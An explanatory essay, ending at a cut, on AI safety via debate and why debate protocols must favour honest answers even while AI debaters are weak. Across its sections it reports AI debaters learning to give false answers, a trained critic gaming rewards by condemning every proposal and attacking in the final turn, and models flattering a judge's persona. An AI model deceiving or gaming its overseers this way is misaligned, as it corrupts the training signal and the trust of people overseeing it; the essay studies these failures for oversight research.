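# Weak debaters in AI safety debate, and why a protocol must work before its agents are competent

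## How debate works, and what makes a debater or a judge weak

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge well unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question before a judge, usually a person, who knows less about it than they do. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that debater. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* to address a weakness in ordinary training from human feedback, where people rate a model's outputs and the ratings guide further training. A rater who cannot tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct will reward both. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Debate adds a second strong system, which has an incentive to point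 out what the overseer would miss.

### The game

The simplest version has five rules.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

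The judge follows an instruction in plain language, such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. Debaters choose their own answers, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. In many later experiments, researchers instead assign one debater the wrong answer to see how often it wins.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. She can't switch to Hawaii, because a debater who abandons her answer loses. The judge has changed their mind twice and has needed to weigh only one point at a time. Under optimal play, the debate doesn't need to cover beaches, prices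 or Alaska's February weather. Each debater picks the line of argument most likely to win, so a single line between strong debaters is evidence about all the lines they left out.

With weaker debaters, the same rules and judge can produce a different verdict. Alaska wins if Bob has never heard of expedited service, and Bali wins without anyone testing it if Alice doesn't think of the passport. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which retells the example, acknowledges that answers get worse when debaters cannot think of the important arguments and counterarguments. It expresses hope that two well-matched sides will at least not produce malicious results.

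The proposal depends on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question to be answered separately for each setting. They hoped that if the claim holds, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium of the game, which is a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own.

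### What optimal play makes possible

The best-known theoretical result about debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. They showed that optimal debaters can lead this judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. In their example, the question is how many primes there are below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers, and the judge can only add and test a single number for primality. Alice states the total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is false and the halves add up to it, at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob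 chooses again, and after a hundred splits they are arguing about one number, which the judge tests. Bob can always defeat a false total by choosing a false half each time, but he cannot defeat a true total if Alice keeps giving true counts.

This depends mostly on optimal play. With optimal play, Alice wins a debate with one statement each if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that she has a statement x such that, for every reply y from Bob, the judge H sides with her on question q. "For every reply" assumes that Bob finds a winning reply whenever one exists. But to know which half of the range has the wrong count, Bob more or less has to count the primes himself. Suppose that Alice hides her error in one half at each split and that Bob picks that half to attack 95% of the time. He picks correctly at all hundred splits with probability 0.95^100, which is about 0.6%. Otherwise, he ends up attacking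 a true count and fails to expose the lie.

Irving and colleagues said that the complexity results were only analogies and that no practical system can play optimally. They hoped that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss arguments without trying to mislead, but they called this "far from a solid argument".

Later theory has lowered the demands on the honest debater. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, observed that earlier work gave both debaters unlimited computation, which left open whether a liar gains an advantage when computation is limited. In their protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. One condition is that the debaters can write out reasoning that a person could check from start to finish, given enough time. The guarantee also covers only a debater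 that follows the prescribed honest strategy, so it doesn't apply to one that keeps making mistakes. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a newer protocol called prover-estimator debate handles more kinds of problem but gives only average-case guarantees, under a weaker notion of equilibrium. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote that it was still unclear whether debate works when the debaters have limited computing power.

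### Knowing more and thinking better

An experiment on debate needs debaters with an advantage over the judge and a known correct answer to check the verdict against. Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues gave the debaters more information than the judge rather than better reasoning. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six of the image's pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar, each committed to a digit in advance, took turns revealing pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. These players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before every move, with full access to the judge, so the result is mainly evidence about nearly optimal play, not about weak debaters.

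Debaters have an information gap over the judge when they can see material that the judge cannot. They have a capability gap when everyone sees the same question and evidence but the debaters know more or reason better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Some of their tasks gave the debaters an article that the judge could not read, while others, in mathematics, logic and science, gave everyone the same material. An honest debater can often close an information gap with one verified quotation. When the gap is in capability, the judge may already have the decisive fact, and the debater has to explain why it is decisive. Kenton and colleagues argued that the long-run difference between people and superhuman AI will extend to many capabilities, which makes results with hidden articles an incomplete guide.

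Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, a protocol in which a single agent, the consultant, argues for one answer unopposed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) to represent a worst case of training from human feedback, in which the expert may be misleading the rater and nobody is present to object. Their judges could question the consultant, who defended the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Kenton and colleagues warned that this even split probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal avoided the problem in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) by using "open" consultancy, where the consultant argues for its own answer.

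### Competence, gap and the judge's knowledge

The phrase "strong debaters, weak judge" covers three quantities that can vary separately: how competent the debaters are on the question, how much more competent they are than the judge, and how much the judge knows about the subject. A designer who measures only one of these can easily blame the wrong part of a failed protocol.

Competence here means the ability to find the flaw in a false argument and explain it. A weak debater often fails to do this on the question being debated, though the same system may be strong on easier questions. A debater can be weak even when it has far more information than the judge. Michael and colleagues gave debaters a whole science-fiction story, about 28,000 characters on average, while the judge saw only the short excerpts they chose to quote. Following the story took no specialist knowledge, so the judges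 lacked only the text. With people as debaters, judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. With GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two protocols. GPT-4 had the same information advantage as the human debaters but used it poorly, though Michael and colleagues allowed that better prompting might have brought out more skill.

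The gap between debater and judge can be small when both are competent. Elasky and colleagues measured how often each of their models solved the test problems alone. On programming problems, the debater Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% and its judge, the smaller Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 percentage points. On abstract visual puzzles, the debater Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%, a gap of 50 points. The gaps differ much more than the debaters' scores do, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. If there is no gap, there is little reason to hold a debate, since the judge could answer the question alone.

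The difference in solve rates may also be the wrong measure of the gap between debater and judge. Another pair on the programming problems, gpt-oss-120B judged by gpt-oss-20B, had a gap of 8.7 points, nearly the same as the Qwen pair. Debate improved the Qwen judge's verdicts but made no measurable difference to the gpt-oss judge's. In the five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tried, debate helped where the critic, the debater who assesses the other's answer, was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the finding fits how debate works, since a debater has to spot an error and does not necessarily have to solve the problem.

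A judge may also be called weak relative to both debaters or only the better one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) places the arguing models and the judge on a single scale of capability. Its weak assumption is that the judge is less capable than the better of the two models, and its strong assumption is that the judge is less capable than both. If only the weak assumption holds, one debater may be less capable than the judge.

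A judge may also know little about a subject in which the debaters are experts. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate between experts in theoretical computer science over whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. The lay judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, which would have been easy to correct. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, which was meant to reveal such misunderstandings.

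A judge can, however, judge well without knowing much about the subject. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. One of them, Alice, still denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who couldn't define any of these terms can see that she is wrong. The example doesn't establish whether real people do this reliably, and Irving and colleagues expected it to leave readers uneasy.

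A judge may also start with false beliefs, which an honest debater has to overcome before the correct answer can seem plausible. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts to judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar topics such as mirror life. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general view of the topic. Before reading any debate, the judges chose the true one of two statements 41.3% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

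### Why verdicts matter more as rewards than as answers

Debate was proposed in 2018 as a training method, although one could also use it to get answers directly, by reading the exchange and believing the winner. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, described debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". Irving and colleagues noted that after training, the system can stop at rule 2 and state its answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep the second debater and trust the answer unless that debater points out a flaw, but they too use no human feedback at this stage. In both arrangements, the human judge no longer takes part by the time anyone relies on the system, so the judge can influence the model only through training. When a person instead decides on the spot whether to accept one model's answer, the arrangement has the structure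 of consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out.

The intended training method is self-play, in which an agent improves by competing against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in Go. Irving and colleagues saw two advantages in this. The opponent gets harder to beat as the agent improves, and the two sides are evenly matched because the same network plays both. But two copies of a weak debater are also evenly matched, and they may well overlook the same flaw. OpenAI acknowledged that self-play had no theoretical guarantee of reaching optimal play. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only after the debaters have converged in training. The theorems therefore do not cover the debates that produce the rewards before that point. The experiments by Kenton and colleagues, like many others, tested models without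 any debate training and used judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, as a stand-in for the quality of the training signal.

When a judge's verdict is used as a reward, a mistake also affects later questions, because training makes the winning kind of argument more likely. Elasky and colleagues add that endorsing a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, since the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable and the second only withholds a reward. Some error is tolerable in low-stakes uses, where a small number of mistakes can do only limited damage, and Buhl and colleagues build their case for debate training around such uses. Random errors merely slow training if the judge is right more often than not, because honest arguments still earn more over thousands of debates. Systematic errors are more harmful. If the judge errs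 whenever a flaw goes unmentioned, training rewards arguments whose flaws the opponent cannot find.

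## What the protocol must do when debaters miss flaws

Training reinforces whatever wins between the current debaters, and early on, one debater often misses the flaw in the other's argument. The protocol must therefore keep the honesty advantage (the win rate of true answers minus the win rate of false answers) at zero or higher, and preferably above zero, at every level of competence that training passes through.

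Whenever the honesty advantage is negative during training, the debaters learn to give false answers. If it is zero, the verdicts carry no information about the truth, and the debaters learn to satisfy the judge's other preferences.

A protocol that fails the requirement for a while could still recover. When false answers are common, a debater that learns to expose them wins more often, so flaw-finding may improve until honesty is the winning strategy again. Irving and colleagues expected self-play to supply a natural curriculum like this. But self-play builds whichever skills win, and while plausible falsehoods are winning, those skills include choosing them. A designer therefore can't count on flaw-finding to catch up in time.

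### Who states the requirement and who implies it

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), come closest to stating this requirement outright. In late 2019 they ran debates at OpenAI about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts, between people who understood the puzzles well. They wrote that honest strategies need "a fundamental, systematic advantage", and they wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Their early free-text debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour, because the dishonest debater could often dodge questions and steer attention away from the flaw.

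That target concerns debaters who know the answer, but the same writeup also describes a possible problem for debaters who are still learning. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. This assumption doesn't affect optimal play, because the best strategy is the same however the judge decides between two liars, but it may harm training. If the judge prefers a fully honest debater to a liar but doesn't reliably prefer the less dishonest of two flawed debaters, a debater gains nothing by becoming slightly more honest, so it may never find the honest strategy that would win.

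Other work only implies the requirement. Buhl and colleagues ask that honesty be the best response at the game's global equilibrium, even for debaters with realistic computing power, so that training can reach it. Training can't reach it if the rewards along the way favor other strategies. They list settling in a local minimum as a possible problem, with no good evidence either way, but set no condition on who should win before convergence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that there is an honest strategy with a feasible number of steps. A weak debater needs such a strategy but may not yet have learned it.

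*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a stronger guarantee that a debater who follows the honest strategy wins whatever the opponent does, with certainty when defending a correct claim and with overwhelming probability when attacking an incorrect one. In the earlier prover-estimator protocol, every dishonest strategy can be beaten, but the strategy that beats it can depend on it in a complicated way. A single strategy that works against every opponent should be easier to learn, but the debater still has to carry it out correctly. The paper also proves that any protocol which treats human judgment as a black box needs some minimum number of queries to find a flawed sub-claim with constant probability. Better rules therefore won't remove the part of the difficulty that comes from the question itself.

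### Near equilibrium, and the hope about matched debaters

The 2018 paper has a short section on play that is near but not at equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hoped that near-optimal debaters would miss arguments without trying to mislead. They separated the question of whether approximately optimal play is honest from that of whether training can find such play. They thought one could study the first question by adding randomness to their theoretical models. They also expected the answer to depend heavily on the judge's instructions, especially on how much the judge values hearing a better argument compared with having flaws pointed out.

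When a debate has many steps, "near" has to mean very near. In the prime-counting game from the previous section, a challenger who was right at 95% of the splits almost never exposed the lie. To expose it even half the time, he would have to be right at 99.3% of them.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell hope that misleading the judge should remain a losing strategy even when debaters are far from optimal, as long as the two sides are reasonably well matched. The 2018 paper raises the concern behind this condition, that a much stronger debater can tell lies the other can't refute, though self-play removes that particular mismatch.

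True and false answers aren't necessarily evenly matched. A false answer has a flaw the opponent can find, which puts it at a disadvantage. But the debater proposing it can choose the most convincing falsehood available, while a debater proposing the true answer has no such choice. Which effect is larger depends on how often the opponent finds the flaw.

### A small model

The following model is only an illustration. It comes from none of the papers discussed here, and its numbers are invented.

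One debater gives an answer and the other objects to it. If the judge accepts the objection, the answer loses, and otherwise it wins. Four quantities determine the result:

- **d** is the flaw-finding rate, the probability that the opponent finds and states the real flaw in a false answer. When the opponent fails, it raises a spurious objection instead.
- **r** is the probability that the judge accepts an objection that identifies a real flaw.
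- **s** is the probability that the judge accepts a spurious objection.
- **b** is the extra win rate that false answers get because a debater can choose them for their plausibility.

A true answer has no real flaw, so it faces only spurious objections and wins with probability 1 − s. A false answer faces a real objection with probability d and a spurious one with probability 1 − d. Leaving b aside, it loses with probability dr + (1 − d)s, which equals s + d(r − s). It therefore wins with probability 1 − s − d(r − s), plus b. Subtracting the second win rate from the first gives

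honesty advantage = d(r − s) − b.

Both debaters find flaws at the same rate, so they are evenly matched, as the 2019 hope requires. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of real objections and 30% of spurious ones.

| Flaw-finding rate d | True answers win | False answers win (b = 0) | Honesty advantage (b = 0) | False answers win (b = 0.1) | Honesty advantage (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
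| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

When b = 0, the hope of 2019 holds. True answers do better as soon as debaters find any flaws at all, and weakness only shrinks that advantage, though it can become very small. Distinguishing a win rate of 70% from one of 65% takes roughly 1,400 debates of each kind by the usual statistical standards, while distinguishing 70% from 40% takes about 40. The requirement includes the words "preferably more often" because noise in training can easily hide a very small advantage.

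With b = 0.1, lying has a higher expected reward than honesty until d exceeds b/(r − s) = 0.2. Two debaters who each find one flaw in ten will therefore learn to lie, even if they are perfectly matched.

If r is below s, finding more flaws lowers the honesty advantage. A judge might accept 30% of real objections, because the real flaws are technical, and 50% of spurious ones, because those are easy to follow. Even with b = 0, the honesty advantage is then −0.02 at d = 0.1 and −0.12 at d = 0.6. A debater facing this judge would do better not to mention the real flaw.

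### Where the advantage of plausible falsehoods comes from

The size of b determines whether the hope about matched debaters holds, and the digit experiment of Irving and colleagues suggests where b comes from. When the judge, an image classifier, saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the digits. But the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on 8 and 9, because a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The experiment also tried all nine possible lies for every image and counted a win for the liar if any worked. Training would search in the same way, by rewarding the falsehoods that a particular judge is worst at rejecting.

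The rules of the game probably contributed. Debaters could reveal only the pixels that belonged to the digit, so an honest player could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Irving and colleagues thought this restriction explained the cluster. If they were right, b depends partly on the protocol, and a designer can lower it by giving honest debaters the evidence they need.

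Another part of b comes from what the judge believes before the debate. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people picked the true one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading any debate, so the false one started 17.4 percentage points ahead. If the debate didn't change a lead of that size, and r − s was 0.5 as in the table, honesty would become the better strategy only at a flaw-finding rate of about 0.35. This is closer to a bad case than a typical one, because the study was designed so that many people started with a misconception, and a good debate should shrink the lead.

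### How good the judge has to be

In 2019, Irving and Askell conjectured that debate would remove a strong judge's biases and add to their reasoning ability, but would magnify a weak judge's biases and weaknesses. If so, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. The 2018 paper had similarly suggested that beyond some level of judge performance, only the debaters' capacity limits what debate can do. Irving and Askell called the threshold only an intuition. They warned that the region between success and failure could be very wide, and that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

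The model reproduces the amplifier when b = 0. The threshold is then at r = s, where the judge accepts real and spurious objections equally often, and a higher d magnifies the result on either side of it. When b is positive, r − s must exceed b/d, so the threshold also depends on the debaters. With b = 0.1, r − s must exceed 0.17 when debaters find 60% of flaws and 0.5 when they find 20%. When they find 10%, it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. A better judge would presumably also be harder to fool with a plausible falsehood, which would lower b. But a judge who evaluates objections well isn't enough to make up for weak debaters, because a judge can only evaluate the objections that somebody raises.

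Even a sensible judge can have r equal to s if it takes objections on trust, because it then accepts good and bad ones alike. In the model, that makes d irrelevant. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps when the judge checks the critic's claims, but not when it summarises them as testimony. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the judge's rate of independent verification fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined the transcript. The critics in those pairings were also no better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of weak critics from that of judges who verified less.

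A designer can't infer which side of the threshold a judge is on from its accuracy without debate. In one setting that Carro and colleagues tested with AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both about 85% accurate without debate, within half a percentage point of each other. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's to 78.9%. The rise was statistically significant (p = .044) and the fall narrowly missed significance (p = .068), so the contrast is only suggestive.

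Observing what happens as the debaters improve is more informative. In the model, each increase in d raises the honesty advantage if r is greater than s and lowers it if r is less than s. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, found that judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill. Accuracy did not rise with skill in double consultancy, where the judge hears an advocate for each answer but the advocates don't respond to each other. Double consultancy came close to debate in accuracy, so an experiment at a single skill level could have missed the difference. A rising trend is some evidence that a judge responds more to real flaws than to spurious ones, at least over the range of skill tested.

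### What the model leaves out

The model treats r and s as fixed, but both will change as debaters learn. A debater that gets better at finding flaws probably also gets better at inventing them. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes this happening in training. One copy of Qwen3-30B proposed solutions to competition mathematics problems, another criticised them, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to accept each proposal. The critic learned to condemn every proposal harshly, whether or not it was correct. In one version it learned to agree at first and then denounce the proposal in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposals kept getting more accurate and ended up more accurate than those from consultancy training.

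The formula suggests how both can happen. Suppose training has pushed s up to 0.8 and r up to 0.95, with d at 0.6 and b at 0. True answers now win only 20% of the time, but false ones win 11%, so a true answer is still the better choice. If nine proposals in ten are correct, judge accuracy has fallen from 69% to 27%. The honesty advantage has stayed positive, though spurious objections have cut it by more than two thirds, from 0.30 to 0.09. These numbers are hypothetical, not measured in the experiment. The researchers treated the experiment cautiously because the results they presented came from a single random seed and they had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy. But the calculation shows why the requirement is about which answers win more often and not about judge accuracy.

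The model also assumes that a true answer comes with a sound argument, but weak debaters will often defend a true answer badly. Under the 2018 rules, a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case to win, however many good points the opponent has made. This lets a short debate stand in for a long one, but it also means an honest debater can lose because of one mistake. Suppose a fraction e of the arguments for true answers contain a flaw, and opponents find these flaws as often as they find those in false answers. The honesty advantage becomes d(1 − e)(r − s) − b, which shrinks both when debaters miss more flaws and when honest debaters make more of them. If half of all honest arguments are flawed, the flaw-finding rate above which honesty has the advantage doubles, from 0.2 to 0.4 in the example with b = 0.1.

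The model doesn't cover cases where both debaters defend falsehoods, which should be common early in training. Barnes and colleagues feared that nothing would favour the less dishonest debater in these cases. A commenter on their post suggested that this debater might have an advantage if debates often end when one side catches the other in a lie, because the debater who lies more will tend to be caught first. The commenter added that this depends on how much judges reward catching an error that doesn't matter to the question.

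A protocol can also meet the requirement on average but fail on some kinds of question. Take b = 0.1 again, and suppose debaters find 60% of flaws on half the questions and none on the other half. The average honesty advantage is 0.05, which satisfies the requirement. But on the second half it is −0.10, and a debater that can tell the two kinds of question apart will learn to lie on that half and be honest on the other. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* explains, the average-case guarantee of prover-estimator debate can leave a small fraction of questions on which trained debaters are dishonest. The newer protocol makes honesty the best policy on each question separately. A designer should apply the requirement to each kind of question that debaters can recognise, because they can adopt a different strategy for each.

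Finally, real debates allow replies, which can help either side. A good reply to a spurious objection lowers s, and an evasive reply to a real one lowers r. The flaw-finding rate can also fall during training. For instance, debaters that become honest can lose practice at exposing lies, which can cause cycles in self-play.

### Whether present models are past the early stage

One could object that debaters are no longer weak enough for the requirement to matter. When Irving and Askell wrote in 2019, AI systems were so far from being able to debate in natural language that they proposed using people as stand-ins. Debate training would now start from a pretrained language model, as Buhl and colleagues assume, rather than from random networks. In 2026, Carro and colleagues found that debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 led people to correct mistaken judgments, and Elasky and colleagues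 found that AI critics improved a weaker judge's verdicts on programming and logic problems. If d is already high, current debaters are outside the dangerous region in the table.

The objection is right about the very beginning of training. A designer who starts with a 2026 model can expect a flaw-finding rate well above zero on many questions. But fluency and flaw-finding are different skills, and the critic that condemned every proposal was fluent. Fluency alone may even do harm, since it makes spurious objections more persuasive and false answers more plausible. Buhl and colleagues also point out that a model may have trouble turning what it has learned from many examples into a step-by-step argument. Such a model could suspect that an answer is wrong without being able to say where, and suspicion alone does not raise d.

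Competence also depends on the question, and the questions will get harder. Buhl and colleagues have in mind AI research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, and they want debate training to continue after the system is in use. Each new kind of task can leave debaters finding few flaws again, now against an opponent that is already good at sounding right. In that respect, the later stages could be worse than the first, when weak debaters were also bad at choosing convincing falsehoods.

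We can learn little about missed flaws from results on easier questions, because when the judge can already see the flaws, it doesn't matter much whether the critic finds them. In the debate-training update, when Qwen3-30B was the judge as well as the debaters, it could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. The accuracy of proposals then rose by similar amounts under debate, consultancy and training on the known correct answers.

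The best defense of the objection is that honesty might carry over. A model that has learned on thousands of checkable questions that lying loses may keep telling the truth on harder ones, where lying would win. This is plausible for a while, because the model uses the same set of weights for every question. But if training continues on the harder questions, it will reward the model for noticing where lying wins. Carry-over could keep a debater honest for a short period in which the honesty advantage is negative, and a designer who relies on it needs to know how long that period is.

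## Choosing a debate format and reward rules that imperfect debaters can use honestly

The rules of a debate partly determine how long false answers keep their advantage in training. Some rules help honest debaters find flaws or get the judge to accept a real objection, and others leave a liar fewer plausible falsehoods to choose from. But nearly every such rule also makes demands on the honest debater that a weak debater may be unable to meet.

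### Fixing the claim in advance

A designer can make each debater state an answer at the start and keep to it. Irving and colleagues measured the effect of this rule in the digit experiment described earlier, where an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and ran the game with either four or six revealed pixels. They trained the judge on random pixels and then froze it. The players could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't misreport them.

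In the committed version, the liar named a digit before play began and won if the judge rated that digit above the true one. In the uncommitted version, the liar did not name a digit and won if the judge preferred any wrong digit to the true one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate, lie left open | Honest win rate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
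| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The two versions differ mainly in when the liar chooses its lie. The committed liar could also choose freely, since any of the nine false digits could win it the game. The researchers averaged the committed games over three runs to reduce noise in the players' search, but the honest player still won 83.8% and 87.7% of games without the averaging. Commitment probably helps because the honest player knows which digit it has to refute. Its two or three pixels can distinguish a 5 from an 8, but they can hardly rule out nine wrong digits at once.

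Commitment also made turn order matter less. In four-pixel games where the liar did not have to commit to a lie, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. When the liar had to commit, the honest player won 86.7% of the time moving second and 83.8% moving first.

These results come from nearly optimal players. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a later rerun of the game, varies the players' strength from random to perfect play. Against a frozen judge, debate's accuracy stayed roughly flat across that range, while consultancy's fell as the consultant got stronger, by between 3.1% and 22.8% depending on the images. Debate never beat a consultant with no skill at choosing evidence by more than 2.9%. In this game, even a random move shows the judge a true piece of the image, and the judge had learned from random pieces.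 A weak debater who argues in words can say something false or irrelevant, so the flat result may not hold for verbal debate.

The main objection to commitment is that a weak debater may commit to a mistake. Since abandoning an answer means losing, an honest debater who discovers her error halfway through has a reason to keep defending it. Irving and colleagues considered treating each statement as the work of a separate agent with its own reward, so that the agent making the seventh statement gains nothing by defending a mistake in the second. The judge would then have to rate individual statements, which may be much harder than picking a winner. In Go, for example, an amateur can see who won without knowing which moves were mistakes.

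### Freedom to agree, and who speaks last

If debaters may choose the same answer, a weak debater who agrees with its opponent doesn't have to invent an opposing case. Elasky and colleagues used such an open format, in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees. Neither may switch sides, and both can win or both can lose. Irving and colleagues had warned against rewarding both debaters for honesty, because nobody has a definition of honesty to check them against, and the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent. Elasky and colleagues did not train their debaters, so their experiment doesn't test that risk.

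Letting the critic agree with the first player can cause problems when the critic must commit early. In the rerun of the pixel game, a critic who had to name a digit early often did best by naming the same digit as the first player. The score was then zero whatever anyone revealed, so neither player had a reason to reveal anything useful. In two-turn debates, a judge trained under this rule read the right digit from the revealed pieces only 58.4% of the time, compared with 92.3% when the critic named no digit and 87.8% when the critic named one after all the evidence was out. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* recommends the last arrangement, because it stops the critic from attacking the first player's answer without ever offering an alternative. The results on digits give this recommendation little support. The first player's own answers, which training is meant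 to improve, were right 88.1% of the time under the recommended rule, 92.6% when the critic named no digit and 93.8% when the critic named one early.

Debaters who can choose their side may choose the one the judge prefers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that language models tended to take the stance that suited the judge's persona rather than the one that matched their prior beliefs. The questions had no known right answer, so this is evidence of flattery more than of lying. The models were also more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed, although their arguments against their beliefs got higher quality ratings in direct comparisons. If the effect on persuasion carries over to factual questions, a weak debater who believes a false answer could be harder to beat than the debaters assigned to lie in most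 experiments.

The same work found that when debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. Speaking last is especially useful to a debater who wants to make a spurious objection, as the critic in the previous section did when it saved its denunciation for the final turn. Irving and colleagues suggested three remedies:

- Both debaters write at the same time, each seeing only earlier rounds. This is symmetrical but may be noisier and harder to learn.
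- The judge reads two debates with the order reversed, which doubles the reading.
- The disadvantaged side gets bonus points, like the 6.5 points that the second player receives in Go. This needs a judge who gives numerical scores.

Simultaneous statements are the easiest of these to adopt, and Elasky and colleagues used them. They also found that removing the rebuttal round did not measurably change the judge's verdicts, since a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. In a short format, a weak debater doesn't have to sustain an argument, but nobody can answer a spurious objection, which may matter more once critics train to win. A designer can check whether a debate is long enough by asking judges for their opinion after each statement. If the last statement still changes their minds, the debate has not converged.

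### Free text and evasion

Naming a digit in the pixel game specifies a claim completely, but a claim in words is much harder to specify, as Barnes and colleagues found in their physics debates. They took their questions from the book *Thinking Physics* and preferred ones that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument settled. They set aside a question about slinkies because videos showed the answer but nobody could explain it. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one.

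At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the researchers planned to collect many verdicts from online crowd workers. The workers hurried, so the researchers switched to more careful judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still failed. The debaters usually knew where the flaw was, so their flaw-finding rate, in the earlier model's terms, was high, but judges too often failed to accept the real objection. A format that fails even when debaters find the flaws will not work for debaters who miss them.

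One of their examples shows the difficulty. An iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a full tub. If the air escapes, does the water spill over? It doesn't, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water. If we ignore the weight of the air, an iceberg with 900 kg of ice displaces 900 litres both before and after. Only the contents of that volume change, perhaps from 700 litres of ice and 200 of air to 900 litres of ice. (These quantities are invented.) The dishonest debater argues that the iceberg sinks lower when the air escapes and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

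In free text, the honest debater can explain all this and still lose. Her opponent can repeat that the iceberg visibly sinks, ignore her question about the total, or say that he doesn't understand it. In one of the actual debates, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. Her opponent pretended not to know what varying density meant, then asked his own question to regain control. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and each side ended up repeating its best point.

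The dishonest debater could also choose how to break the problem down, and then make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such a case than when they built their own. Barnes and colleagues therefore wanted both debaters to present a case and attack the other's, and to do so simultaneously.

### Recursion and ambiguity

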